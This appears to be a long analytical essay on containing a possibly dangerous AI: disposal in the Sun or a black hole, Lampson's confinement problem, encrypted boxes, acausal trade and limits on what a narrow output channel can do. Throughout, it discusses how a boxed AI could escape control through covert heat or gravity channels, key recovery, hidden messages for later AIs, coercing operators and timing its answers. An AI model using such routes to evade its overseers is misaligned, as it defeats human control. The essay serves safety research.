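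The Sun would not hold back a signal from the machine's destruction for long. The machine would burn up at or above the surface, and the light would reach the Earth in eight minutes. Energy from the Sun's core takes many thousands of years to reach the surface, because light scatters off particles again and again on the way, but the machine would never get near the core. The flash would be hard to spot, because a one-tonne machine would release only about as much energy as a square kilometre of the Sun's surface gives off in three seconds.

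Some of the machine's atoms might also escape the Sun. Sunlight strips electrons from atoms that boil off above the surface, and the solar wind can then carry the resulting ions outwards, as it does with material from comets that graze the Sun. At a typical solar wind speed of 400 kilometres per second, the ions would reach the Earth's distance in about four days.

The Sun could isolate an AI only by destroying it, because an AI that somehow survived below the surface would have other ways to communicate. *Neutrinos*, particles that hardly interact with matter, travel from the Sun's centre to its surface in just over two seconds. In 2012, physicists at Fermilab in the United States used a neutrino beam to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock at about one bit every ten seconds, though they needed a huge particle accelerator to do it. Sound is simpler but slower, taking about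 an hour to travel from the centre to the surface. Astronomers already observe vibrations at the surface to study the Sun's interior.

### Crossing the horizon

A black hole would hold even a machine that nothing could destroy. Inside the event horizon, every possible path leads inwards, so no engine or transmitter is any use. The radius of the horizon is

r = 2GM/c²,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the hole's mass and c is the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, this is about 3 kilometres.

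To somebody watching from far away, the machine's signals would fade as it approached the horizon. Each crest of a radio wave takes longer to climb out than the one before, and the frequency falls exponentially:

f(t) = f₀ e^(−t/τ), with τ = 4GM/c³.

For a hole of ten solar masses, τ is about 0.2 milliseconds. The frequency drops to less than a hundredth of its original value in one millisecond, and to about a 26,000th in two. The signal also ends completely, because radio waves consist of separate particles (photons) and the machine can send only a limited number before it crosses the horizon. With a one-kilowatt transmitter, the last photon would escape about ten milliseconds after the fading began. But the horizon doesn't block messages the machine sent earlier, on its way in.

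The machine might be torn apart before it reaches the horizon, because a black hole pulls harder on the nearer side of an object than on the farther side. At the horizon of a ten-solar-mass hole, the difference across one metre is about ten million times the Earth's gravity. At the horizon of the hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has about 4 million solar masses, the difference is less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, so a machine could cross undamaged and carry on working.

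An AI inside a black hole would not last long. In *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson guesses that a person who jumped into a supermassive black hole might have a couple of hours of privacy before its gravity tore them apart. Under general relativity, the standard theory of gravity, they would have a couple of hours in a black hole of around a billion solar masses, but at most about a minute in the supermassive one in the Milky Way.

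Aaronson also points out that a determined snoop could jump into the black hole too, but could never tell anyone outside what they had learned. That would suit an AI's designers. His other objection, about what happens when the black hole evaporates, is more serious for them.

### How long a black hole lasts

In 1974, Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole should glow as if it were a warm object. *Quantum Mechanics of Black Holes* derives the temperature, which in everyday units is

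T = ħc³/(8πGMk),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. Smaller holes are hotter, so a hole loses mass faster and faster as it shrinks. Treating it as a perfect emitter of light with the area of its horizon gives a simple estimate of its lifetime:

t = 5120πG²M³/(ħc⁴) ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds × (M in kilograms)³.

| Mass | Width of the horizon | Estimated lifetime |
|---|---|---|
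| 3,500 tonnes | 10⁻²⁰ metres | 1 hour |
| 56 Earths | 1 metre | 10⁵⁶ years |
| 1 Sun | 6 kilometres | 2 × 10⁶⁷ years |
| 4.3 million Suns | 25 million kilometres | 2 × 10⁸⁷ years |

The hole that evaporates in an hour is about 160,000 times narrower than a proton, so no machine could fit inside. The hole would also turn its entire mass into radiation, releasing energy equal to about 75 million megatonnes of TNT, close to some estimates for the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. If a one-tonne machine were instead crushed until it formed its own black hole, by the same formula that hole would explode in less than a ten-millionth of a second, with the energy of about 21,000 megatonnes.

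A black hole one metre wide would be barely wide enough for a box of that width, but its gravity would tear the box apart while the box was still kilometres away. The hole would take 10⁵⁶ years to evaporate, while the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

The formula is only approximate. *Time Dependence of Hawking Radiation Entropy* (Page, 2013) gives a lifetime of 1.16 × 10⁶⁷ years for a hole with the mass of the Sun, a little over half the formula's estimate. Its detailed calculation includes both light and *gravitons*, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The formula is much less accurate for tiny holes, which are hot enough to emit every known kind of particle. A 3,500-tonne hole would really last around twenty seconds. A hole that lasted an hour would need a mass of about 20,000 tonnes, though it would still be far smaller than a proton.

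Aaronson's blog post gives a lifetime of 10⁷⁰ years for a black hole with the mass of the Sun, which is several hundred times too long. That figure would be right for a hole of eight to ten solar masses. His later lecture notes, *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016), give about 10⁶⁷ years, which agrees with both calculations. The post also gives 10¹⁰⁰ years for the holes at the centres of galaxies, but this is right only for those of 80 billion solar masses or more.

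No black hole that formed from a star has begun to shrink. One with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 0.00000006 degrees above absolute zero, while the faint radiation that fills space is at 2.7 degrees. The hole therefore absorbs more energy than it emits, and will do so until the universe is much colder. Only black holes with less than about 60 per cent of the Moon's mass could be shrinking now.

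### Whether the information returns

In Hawking's calculation, the radiation depends only on the hole's mass, electric charge and spin, so an AI and an equal mass of sand would make the hole emit the same radiation. If the hole then disappeared, nothing would remain to show which had fallen in. This would be better for reduced impact than any explosion, because it would destroy the evidence completely. But it would break the rule that an isolated quantum system never loses information.

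The best-known reason to think the information survives comes from string theory. According to a conjecture called *AdS/CFT*, a universe with gravity can be exactly equivalent to a quantum system without gravity. Ordinary quantum systems do not lose information, so black holes in such a universe cannot lose it either. Aaronson's lecture notes describe the conjecture as well supported but unproven. It also applies to universes with a negative cosmological constant, whereas the way ours is expanding suggests a positive one.

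Physicists disagree about whether the information survives, although popular accounts often say that they now agree it does. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) found only a narrow majority for survival among 1,675 people who answered an open online survey, run with the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*. Some 30.5 per cent thought that the information comes out in Hawking radiation, 23.7 per cent that it stays in a *remnant*, a tiny object left over when evaporation ends, and 18.8 per cent that it is lost. The respondents were not a random sample of physicists, but an earlier survey of specialists had similar results. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) reports that 27 per cent of those who answered this question at a 2024 conference chose Hawking radiation, 26 per cent a remnant and 22 per cent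 permanent loss.

A remnant would keep the AI's information for even longer. Bianchi, Brandsema and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum lifetime of a black hole*, assume that all the information gets out, but only after the hole has shrunk to about the *Planck mass*, roughly 20 micrograms. Very little energy is then left to carry an enormous amount of information. In their simplified model, the power needed grows with the square of the rate at which information comes out. Releasing the same information over twice the time therefore takes half as much energy, so a remnant with little energy has to release it slowly.

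With so little energy available, the release has to be extremely slow. The minimum time grows with the fourth power of the hole's original mass. If the model contains a single type of particle, a hole with the mass of the Sun would need about 10¹⁰⁴ years. Under a further assumption about the remnant's stability, the time becomes exponentially longer.

### When the information would return

Even if the radiation carries the information, most of its early particles contain none of it on their own. As in an exploding gas, the information is in correlations, in this case between the radiation and what remains inside the black hole. Physicists measure this missing information with *entanglement entropy*, which rises as the black hole emits radiation, then has to fall back to zero by the end if no information is lost.

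Page calculates when the entropy starts to fall, assuming that the hole mixes its contents quickly and thoroughly. This moment, the *Page time*, comes after about 54 per cent of the hole's life, when it still has 77 per cent of its original mass. For a hole with the Sun's mass, that is 6.2 × 10⁶⁶ years. Armstrong's examiner, looking fifty years after the AI fell in, would find practically nothing about it in the radiation.

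In 2019, Geoffrey Penington and a separate group of physicists found the same rise and fall by calculating the entropy from the theory of gravity. In their method, part of the hole's interior, called an *island*, can count as part of the radiation. For each possible island, they add a quarter of the area of its boundary, in suitable units, to the entropy of the matter and radiation. The smallest total is the entropy of the radiation. Early on, having no island gives the smallest total. After the Page time, an island that covers most of the interior gives a smaller one, which falls as the hole shrinks.

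This strengthened the case that the information returns, but it does not explain how the information gets out or how to read it. Many of the calculations also use simplified universes, and critics argue that islands appear in some of them only because the graviton there has mass. Physicists generally think the real graviton has none. Later work, such as *Island of acoustic black hole in Schwarzschild spacetime* (2025), has applied the method to other kinds of hole. The dispute continues, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) cites several papers about islands from the same year.

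A black hole past its Page time would be a bad place to hide anything. In *Black holes as mirrors*, Hayden and Preskill (2007) imagine that Alice wants to destroy her diary before Bob can read it. Bob is a forensic scientist who can reconstruct burnt pages from ash and smoke, so she throws the diary into a black hole.

They begin with a model that ignores quantum mechanics. The hole is a long string of bits, and Bob knows all of them except the k bits of the diary. The hole shuffles everything together in a way that Bob also knows, and then releases the bits one at a time. Each bit he receives rules out about half of the diaries that are still possible. After k + c bits, the chance that any wrong diary still fits is at most

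2⁻ᶜ.

For a forty-bit message, Bob needs only sixty bits of radiation to reduce the chance of a mistake to less than one in a million.

In the quantum version, Bob can do this only if the hole has passed the half-way point and he holds the radiation it has already emitted. The hole is then so strongly correlated with that radiation that having it serves Bob as well as knowing what was inside the hole. If Alice uses a young hole, Bob learns nothing until the half-way point, when her secrets suddenly come out.

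Hayden and Preskill estimate that an old black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about a millisecond to mix in the new information, though they call their assumptions about its dynamics speculative. At the emission rate Page calculates, the hole would then release a few hundred bits per second. Forty bits would take a fraction of a second to come out, and a one-terabyte AI program would take several centuries.

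Every black hole astronomers have found is young in this sense, because it has existed for only a tiny fraction of its possible life. Even under the most pessimistic version of the theory, no information from an AI that fell into one could leak out through Hawking radiation for at least 10⁶⁶ years.

### Whether anyone could read it

Even with enough radiation to reconstruct the diary, Bob might not be able to do the calculation. Hayden and Preskill left open the possibility that it was hopelessly hard. Harlow and Hayden (2013) argue in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls* that it almost certainly is, at least while the black hole still exists.

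Harlow and Hayden were responding to a paradox in which somebody decodes a black hole's early radiation and then jumps in to compare the result with what is inside. If the radiation contains n bits, the hole lasts for a time proportional to n^(3/2). Harlow and Hayden conjecture that the decoding time generally grows exponentially with the entropy of the remaining hole. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of around 10⁷⁷, so if they are right, it would evaporate long before the decoding was finished.

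Nobody has proved this. Harlow and Hayden showed that a fast decoding method that worked in every case would also let quantum computers quickly solve a large class of problems that researchers think are too hard for them. Aaronson's lecture notes use a safer assumption, that some calculations are easy to perform but hard for even a quantum computer to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on a similar assumption. But the proofs use specially constructed states. For a typical black hole, the notes give only an intuitive argument that decoding would be at least as hard.

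There may be ways to decode a black hole's radiation before the hole evaporates. According to the notes, other researchers showed that someone could prepare a black hole whose radiation would be easy to decode, but only after an exponentially long calculation before it formed. The physicist John Preskill wondered whether adding particles to a black hole every day could make it last long enough to finish the decoding.

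The difficulty also depends on some of the information still being inside the black hole. Somebody who had the whole system and knew every step of the process could easily run it backwards, according to the notes. Harlow and Hayden say their argument does not stop a distant observer with unlimited time and memory from studying the radiation as carefully as they like. Once the hole had evaporated, such an observer could in principle recover everything. They would first have to catch all of the radiation, and Aaronson mentions the usual thought experiment of surrounding the hole with perfect mirrors until it is gone.

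### Evaporation as an output channel

Nothing in the physics of black holes lets the designers restrict a hole's evaporation to one pattern for each permitted message, as the reader wanted. A hole's entropy is a quarter of its horizon's area in Planck units, or

S = 4πM²,

with M in Planck masses. Physicists usually take the entropy to be the natural logarithm of the number of states that the hole could be in.

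A black hole with only a thousand possible states would have a mass of about 16 micrograms, and one with enough states for a forty-bit message would have a mass of about 32 micrograms. At masses this small, Hawking's calculation is no longer reliable, and the horizon would be far too small to contain any machine. A hole one metre wide has an entropy of about 4 × 10⁶⁹ bits, so its radiation could take vastly more forms than the designers wanted to allow.

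The designers could instead sort all the possible patterns of radiation into a thousand groups and assign a laser setting to each. But until the Page time, the pattern would have almost nothing to do with the AI's message, so the laser setting would be practically random, like a message from the agitated gas in Armstrong's room. After the Page time, somebody would have to decode the radiation, and anyone who succeeded could recover the AI's entire memory rather than just one of a thousand answers.

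Evaporation therefore cannot replace the wire as a way to get answers out. To give a useful answer, the AI has to send it before reaching the horizon, through an ordinary transmitter that the designers have limited in some other way.

### The journey to a black hole

The nearest known black hole, Gaia BH1, is about 1,560 light years away. The Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far, reached 192 kilometres per second at its closest approach to the Sun. At that speed, reaching Gaia BH1 would take about 2.4 million years. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, it would take more than 15,000 years.

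If the AI were running during the journey, the designers would need another way to contain it until it arrived. If it stayed off until it was about to fall in, its answer would take 1,560 years to reach Earth, far too long to help with a comet.

The designers could also let the AI work near the Earth and send it to the black hole afterwards. The hole would then only dispose of the machine, which the Sun could do in about two months. Either way, safety would depend on the room where the AI worked. No black hole could recapture anything that had already escaped from it. By the time the spacecraft reached Gaia BH1, light that left during the AI's working hour would be about 2.4 million light years away, nearly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy.

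## Channels the designers did not intend

Designers can block only the leaks they have thought of. Lampson (1973) described this problem for ordinary computer programs in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner.

### Lampson's confinement problem

If the program simply does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence. A leak usually leaves no sign that anything has happened. Lampson lists seven ways in which data might get out and sorts the channels into three groups:

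- *Storage channels* are places where the program can write something that somebody else reads later, such as a file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that everyone expects, such as the bill for using the program, which its owner also sees.
- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information at all. Lampson's example is the program's effect on how fast the rest of the computer runs.

In Armstrong's room, the wire is a legitimate channel, a pattern scratched into the wall would be a storage channel, and the electricity meter down the corridor is a covert channel. Lampson thought that a strict format could limit the information leaked through the bill to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating the leak would take much more drastic measures. Tens of bits could be enough to aim the laser, which takes only forty.

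Even a faint covert channel can matter. Lampson points out that if the program affects the computer's performance at all, a suitable code can carry information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. Suppose a program can shift some reading by a hundredth of its usual random fluctuation. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve, each reading can carry at most about 0.00007 bits, so sending forty bits would take more than 550,000 readings. Within Armstrong's one-hour limit, the program could send at most about a quarter of a bit at one reading a second, or about 260 bits at a thousand readings a second.

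The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the program never calls any other program. Lampson rejects this as quite impractical, because even sharing a processor can leak information. He prefers *masking*, in which the customer decides in advance what goes into every legitimate and covert channel. The operating system then enforces those decisions, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless activity. If masking takes too many resources, the customer can accept a small leak and limit its size.

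According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance.

Masking also requires a complete list of channels. Lampson believed that the list was finite, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the sake of argument, he assumed that his own examples covered them all.

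Later experience supports his caution. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two design flaws in modern processors that could let a program read data it was not supposed to access. Manufacturers had been selling affected processors for years, which is good evidence that designers overlook channels in real systems. The flaws are of little relevance to idealised boxes, because both depend on sharing a processor, and the AI in such a box would have its computer to itself.

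In Lampson's problem, a leak of confidential data does harm only if somebody reads it, but any influence on the outside counts as a leak from Armstrong's room, whether or not anyone understands it. Masking could still help, since the aim is to make the outside world look the same whatever the AI does.

### Heat

Every working computer warms its surroundings. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that some of this heat is unavoidable. Resetting a bit to 0, when it could have been either 0 or 1, turns two possible states of the memory into one. The fundamental laws do not merge states in this way, so the difference must pass into the surroundings, and it does so as heat. The minimum for each bit is

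E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Under this bound, overwriting a one-terabyte AI program would have to release only about 23 billionths of a joule. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid releasing even that much, but Armstrong wants the AI's mind thoroughly overwritten after an hour.

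Real computers release far more heat. A one-kilowatt machine gives off 3.6 million joules in an hour. A tonne of water inside the room could absorb that heat and warm by less than 1 °C, but the heat has to come out eventually, and insulation only delays it.

The heat might leak information if it varies with what the AI is thinking. Designers could mask this by making the machine draw constant power, so that its heat would reveal only that it had been on. They could hide that too, with a heater that gives off the same amount of heat when the switching event fails. The worlds given X and not-X would then contain roughly equal amounts of waste heat, though the match would never be perfect.

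### Gravity and the black hole that spoils an experiment

Gravity passes through every barrier, including a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If the AI moves a one-kilogram tool a metre closer to the wall, the tool's pull on an object about ten metres away changes by roughly 10⁻¹³ metres per second squared, or about a hundred-trillionth of the Earth's gravity. Designers could ignore this change for most purposes, but an observer with perfect instruments could use it to work out where the AI puts things, whatever the walls are made of.

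In *Black Holes Decohere Quantum Superpositions*, Danielson, Satishchandran and Wald (2022) describe an extreme case, a thought experiment in which an experimenter called Alice works in a laboratory that shuts out every ordinary disturbance. She puts a particle into a *superposition*, a quantum state in which it is in two places at once, and later brings the two parts back together. An experiment will then show that the superposition is intact, unless something somewhere has recorded which place the particle was in. Such a record would destroy the superposition even if nobody ever looked at it, a loss physicists call *decoherence*.

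Satishchandran (2025), in *Black Holes, Entanglement and Decoherence*, considers what happens if Bob is inside a nearby black hole. The particle's gravity reaches into the hole and depends slightly on which of the two places the particle is in. Bob could therefore measure it and find out where the particle was, which would destroy Alice's superposition. But then Alice could tell from outside that Bob had made a measurement, and nothing that happens inside a black hole can affect the outside. To avoid this contradiction, the superposition must decay whether or not Bob is there.

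The mechanism is a very faint kind of radiation. When Alice separates the two parts, her particle sends photons or gravitons across the horizon. By moving it slowly, she can make their total energy as small as she likes, but she cannot do the same for their number, which grows in proportion to the time she keeps the parts separated. If the expected number is N, the fraction of coherence she loses is

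1 − e^(−N/2).

This is 39 per cent when N is 1 and more than 99 per cent when N is 10. Based on the trace distance, the best possible measurement behind the horizon would identify the particle's location about 90 per cent of the time when N is 1.

For everyday objects near the Earth, the effect is negligible. Satishchandran calculates that a one-kilogram object in a superposition of two positions a metre apart would lose its coherence in about a second at the innermost stable orbit of a black hole with the mass of the Sun. But the time grows with the tenth power of the distance from the black hole, so the same formula gives more than 10¹³⁹ years for an object on the Earth and the black hole Gaia BH1.

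Nobody has measured the effect. The physicist Alex Lupsasca, who was not involved in the work, told Science News that he thought it was true and that any eventual theory of quantum gravity would have to include it. The magazine also reports that the team found the same effect for the cosmic horizon at the edge of the visible universe, so moving away from black holes would not completely avoid it.

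*Comparing the decoherence effects due to black holes versus ordinary matter* (Biggs and Maldacena, 2024) shows that the random internal motions of any warm, ordinary object also respond to the particle's field and destroy the superposition. For electric fields, an ordinary object can fairly easily match the effect of a black hole of the same size, but for gravity its effect is weaker than the black hole's.

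A star can cause decoherence that keeps growing with time because of the matter inside it. In *Local Description of Decoherence of Quantum Superpositions by Black Holes*, Danielson, Satishchandran and Wald (2024) find that the curved space around the star would not do this alone. The walls of Alice's laboratory and the ground beneath it are also made of warm matter, and they are much closer than any star or black hole.

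None of this makes Armstrong's room more dangerous, because a record behind a horizon cannot influence anyone outside. But no real room can meet the requirement of "no trace anywhere". Designers can only ask for traces too faint to matter, which is why Armstrong gives his imaginary examiner noisy data.

### Running the AI in encrypted form

Designers could try to make heat and radiation meaningless instead of blocking them. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposes doing this with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

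For example, someone can hide the number 5 by adding a secret 17, and hide 8 by adding a secret 30. A stranger who adds the results, 22 and 38, gets 60 without learning either original number. Anyone who knows the secrets can subtract their sum, 47, to get 13. *Fully* homomorphic encryption allows multiplication as well as addition, which together are enough for any computation with a fixed number of steps. The computer scientist Craig Gentry had recently shown how to do it, assuming that a mathematical problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard to solve.

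Christiano's box works like this:

1. The designers encrypt the AI and its data, and run it without decrypting anything.
2. The AI writes an answer, which also comes out in encrypted form.
3. The designers destroy the AI and run a checking program on the encrypted answer.
4. They decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the answer passed.
5. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else.

In his main example, the answer is the code of a new AI, and the checking program tests whether that AI is provably friendly. If it is, the designers run it in encrypted form too and decrypt only its output.

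The computer still gives off heat and radiation, but anyone who could use these to tell whether it was running the AI or a harmless program would have found a way to break the encryption. So as long as the encryption holds, no feasible calculation could detect any effect of the AI's thoughts outside the computer.

This fits Armstrong's comparison well. If the designers ran an encrypted dummy program whenever the switching event failed, the worlds given X and not-X would look the same to anyone who could not break the code. Unlike Armstrong's AI, which has to choose to leave no trace, this one would have no choice.

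The weakest physical point is the secret key. Computations that use the key also give off radiation, and Christiano accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI with detailed enough sensor data might recover the key from it. He suggests running those computations on a quantum computer, or shredding the key. A later project, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, aims for a stronger kind of encryption, in which even unlimited computing power cannot recover the data without the key.

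Encryption also does not make the answer safe once people decrypt it. In the comments, Christiano says the weak point is the friendliness test, not the quarantine. He also doubts that the quarantine would last long if the AI were doing productive work for society, since people would almost certainly let it out without being asked.

The other drawback is the extra computation. A forum essay, *FHE can't save us*, estimates that running a computation in encrypted form takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much work as running it normally. These figures were not measured on a large AI system. At the low end, an hour of the AI's normal computation would take about six weeks on the same hardware, and at the high end it would take 114 years. If the designers added machines to keep the time to an hour, an AI that normally used one kilowatt would need between a megawatt and a gigawatt (a gigawatt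 is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor). The essay concludes that such boxes are unlikely to arrive in time to matter, even if hardware improves dramatically.

### Messages for a later AI

An AI that cannot reach anyone now might still influence AIs developed later. One reader of *Reduced impact AI* suggested that it might subtly change the chances of particular kinds of AI being developed. Another thought it might hide an inert message that the examiner would miss but a much later AI could read.

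Armstrong agreed that this was a problem, but pointed out that it requires a dangerous AI to exist later, which would be very bad anyway. This answer is reasonable if the later AI would be just as dangerous without the message. It is less convincing if the message makes that AI dangerous, for example by giving a fairly harmless system a goal or a plan.

Because the examiner has unlimited intelligence, it can decode anything a later AI could decode from the same data. But its data are noisy, and a later AI could have better instruments. If the noise hides everything smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, the examiner would miss a pattern of marks a thousand times smaller that a later AI could read under a good microscope. The noise therefore has to be finer than anything a future reader could measure, which makes it harder for an honest AI to go unnoticed.

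### Influence through being predicted

A boxed AI might influence people without sending any message. One reader of Christiano's post imagined an AI that could create humanlike minds inside its encrypted box. Anyone who had studied the AI would know that it might do this, and might torture those minds until somebody let it out. Switching off the AI might also kill those minds. The operator would feel this pressure as soon as the program started. Christiano thought that running the AI in the box was no worse in this respect than having its code exist at all.

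*Acausal trade* is a more general version of the idea. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* describes it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate. If such deals are possible, an AI in a perfectly sealed room might serve a distant agent's goals because it expects that agent to serve the AI's goals in return. The idea is speculative and matters only for an AI that reasons this way, since one that considered only what its actions cause would see no reason to keep its side of the deal.

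Armstrong (2015), in *Acausal trade barriers*, tries to remove the incentive. He imagines two AIs that cannot affect each other. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each can cooperate by making ten of the item the other wants, or defect by making one of the item it wants itself. Both know that they reason identically and so will make the same choice. If both cooperate, each gets ten of its favourite items, and if both defect, each gets one, so they cooperate without exchanging a signal.

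The penalty function R would not discourage this. Stapley cannot tell whether Clippy is running, so it makes the ten paperclips in either case, and the worlds given X and not-X contain the same number of Stapley's paperclips. Armstrong uses this fact to change what Clippy values. If p is the number of paperclips, Clippy's new goal is

p′ = p − E(p | not-X),

the number of paperclips minus the number to expect if Clippy had never started. Stapley's goal changes in the same way.

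| | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if Clippy runs | 10 | 1 |
| Paperclips expected if Clippy never starts | 10 | 0 |
| Clippy's new score, p′ | 0 | 1 |

Clippy now gets no credit for paperclips that Stapley would have made anyway, so both AIs defect. A reader objected that whoever chooses the goals can obviously make the AIs defect. Armstrong replied that the change removes whatever an AI gains from such deals but leaves what it gains by acting directly, and that the designers don't have to know what the deals are.

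Armstrong's formula also seems to resist a trick that one reader worried about, in which an AI rewarded for its own contribution replaces everyone else who makes paperclips with copies of itself. The AI would gain nothing unless the copies made more paperclips, because the number expected given not-X would stay the same.

The barrier is weaker if a trading partner can find out whether the AI is running. Suppose Stapley would make paperclips only if Clippy had started. The expected number of paperclips given not-X then falls to zero, and Clippy again scores 10 by cooperating. Armstrong mentioned such partners in reply to a reader's question. He was then asked whether they could also check if Clippy's goal was p or p′, since otherwise the point seemed moot. He answered that they could estimate the probability, as in any acausal trade.

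Armstrong wrote that he was still quite confused by acausal trade and had replaced it with a simpler problem that he understood better. In that problem, the two AIs are perfectly symmetrical, which real trading partners would probably not be.

He later considered an AI that suspects it is in a simulation. The people running the simulation could see whether X had happened and reward the AI accordingly. Those rewards would count towards its score, so it would have a reason to do what they wanted. He suggested giving the AI a goal that applies only in worlds that roughly follow the known laws of physics. Such an AI would dismiss even overwhelming evidence of a simulation as a fluke, and would be useless if it were in one. A milder version gives unrealistic worlds less weight instead of none, but the AI must not be able to change the weights through its own actions.

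## How much harm the permitted output can carry

An AI whose designers have closed every leak can affect the world only through its answer. Armstrong and Levinstein still call the wire that carries this answer an "unsafe output channel". Their method blocks the AI's other routes to the outside but doesn't penalize the AI for the answer's effects, so nothing in the method stops the answer from being dangerous.

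### A correct answer that changes the world

They exempt the message so that a low-impact AI can still have a large, useful effect. Without the exemption, the AI might also try to counteract the consequences of its own answers, as wedrifid's halting-problem oracle does in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Asked whether a program ever stops, the oracle foresees that the correct answer, "yes", will lead the researchers to a new energy technology, and that refusing to answer would probably be even worse. It concludes that it must minimise its effect on the world, and the story ends with the word "BOOM!". None of these predictions depends on anything chaotic, so Christiano's argument about hurricanes doesn't help.

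Suppose the penalty weight μ is 10 and the task is worth 1 point. If answering "yes" gives an R of 0.5, the AI scores −4. If refusing gives an R of 0.6, it scores −6. In the earlier examples, the AI could always score 0 by doing nothing, but here it is penalized even for refusing. If answering and then wrecking the researchers' laboratory brought R down to 0.3, the AI would score −2, which is better than either of the other options.

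Another commenter suggested comparing the real world with one in which a program idles for a billion steps and then gives the same answer as the AI. Armstrong's agitated gas later served the same purpose. The new technology then appears in both worlds, so the AI has no reason to prevent it, but also no reason to prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong considered a compromise that reduces the penalty for effects that pass through the wire. That would discourage some harmful answers but also bring back part of the problem with the halting oracle.

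A correct answer can do harm even if the AI means none, because people decide how to use it. wedrifid would have been comfortable switching on a correctly built oracle of this kind only if access were limited to wedrifid and a few trusted people. Giving people in general a superintelligence's knowledge might be as risky as releasing an unreliable AI that could improve itself.

### Counting the possible messages

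If N bits are the AI's only influence, a simple calculation limits how much more dangerous the AI can be than chance. Let d(m) be the probability of a disaster if people receive the message m. There are 2ᴺ possible messages, and a random process would send each of them with probability 2⁻ᴺ. The probability of a disaster under a random message, or the base rate, is therefore

p = 2⁻ᴺ × Σ d(m),

where the sum runs over all the messages. At worst, the AI picks the most dangerous one. The danger of a single message cannot be greater than the sum for all of them, which is 2ᴺ × p, so

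P(disaster) ≤ 2ᴺ × p.

This holds however clever or malicious the AI is. If the danger of a message depends on circumstances that only the AI knows, the same argument applies to each set of circumstances, and therefore to their average.

With a base rate of one in a million, the limits are:

| Bits | Possible messages | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in 1,000 |
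| 20 | About a million | No guarantee |
| 40 | About a trillion | No guarantee |

The risk reaches the limit only if a single message accounts for all the danger and the AI chooses it, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a disaster is likely. If every message were equally dangerous, the AI's choice would make no difference to the risk. But to guarantee a risk below one in a thousand for a forty-bit message, the designers would need a base rate of about one in a thousand trillion.

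The same calculation limits how much good the AI can do. Ten bits can make success nearly certain only if a random message would succeed at least once in about a thousand tries. A narrow channel is therefore best suited to tasks in which a random message often succeeds and almost never causes a disaster. Aiming the laser is unsuitable because a random forty-bit message has only about a one in a trillion chance of being right.

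### When the base rate can be known

The base rate must describe what happens when people believe a random message is the AI's real answer. If they knew that a gas had produced it, they would ignore it, and the comparison would be worthless. For wedrifid's yes-or-no question, the right comparison is a coin toss that the researchers mistake for the oracle's answer. The real oracle can at most double the risk from that coin toss.

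Designers can sometimes calculate part of the base rate. Seen from the Moon, the Earth covers about one part in 15,000 of the sky, so a laser pointed in a random direction would hit it about once in 15,000 tries. Forty bits would be more than enough for a malicious AI to aim the laser at the Earth, but the designers could rule out in advance every direction that hits it.

The designers could also inspect every possible message. At one second each, ten-bit messages would take 17 minutes and forty-bit messages about 35,000 years. Trying out random messages is no easier. To be 95 per cent confident that the base rate of disaster is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a disaster, and each trial could cause one. Past experience may be enough for familiar choices, such as which of several similar drugs to test first.

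The base rate is of little use for a long text or the design of an unfamiliar machine. Random characters are almost always gibberish and probably harmless, but 2ᴺ is so large that the limit does not rule out harm from a message that somebody composed. Length also matters when people read the message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, but had no advantage over coached debaters when limited to human message lengths and writing speeds.

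### The moment of answering

An AI that can choose when to answer controls more bits than its message contains. An hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds, so choosing one of them adds about 22 bits. A yes-or-no answer then carries about 23 bits, and the AI can raise the base rate by a factor of about 7 million instead of 2. The exact time can matter even if nobody notices it. For example, an answer might arrive just before a stock market closes, or while the only person who would have questioned it is away.

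Chess gives some idea of how valuable good timing can be. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of a chess program play each other at the level of a human past the beginner stage. A much stronger program could suggest a few moves to White. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and each average score came from a million games.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
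| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move at a well-chosen moment | 0.705 |
| Two moves at well-chosen moments | 0.822 |

One well-timed suggestion helped far more than five random ones. Part of the advantage came from the positions themselves, because some offer much more room for improvement than others. The helper could also watch the game, whereas an AI in a sealed room would have to predict when its answer would have the most effect.

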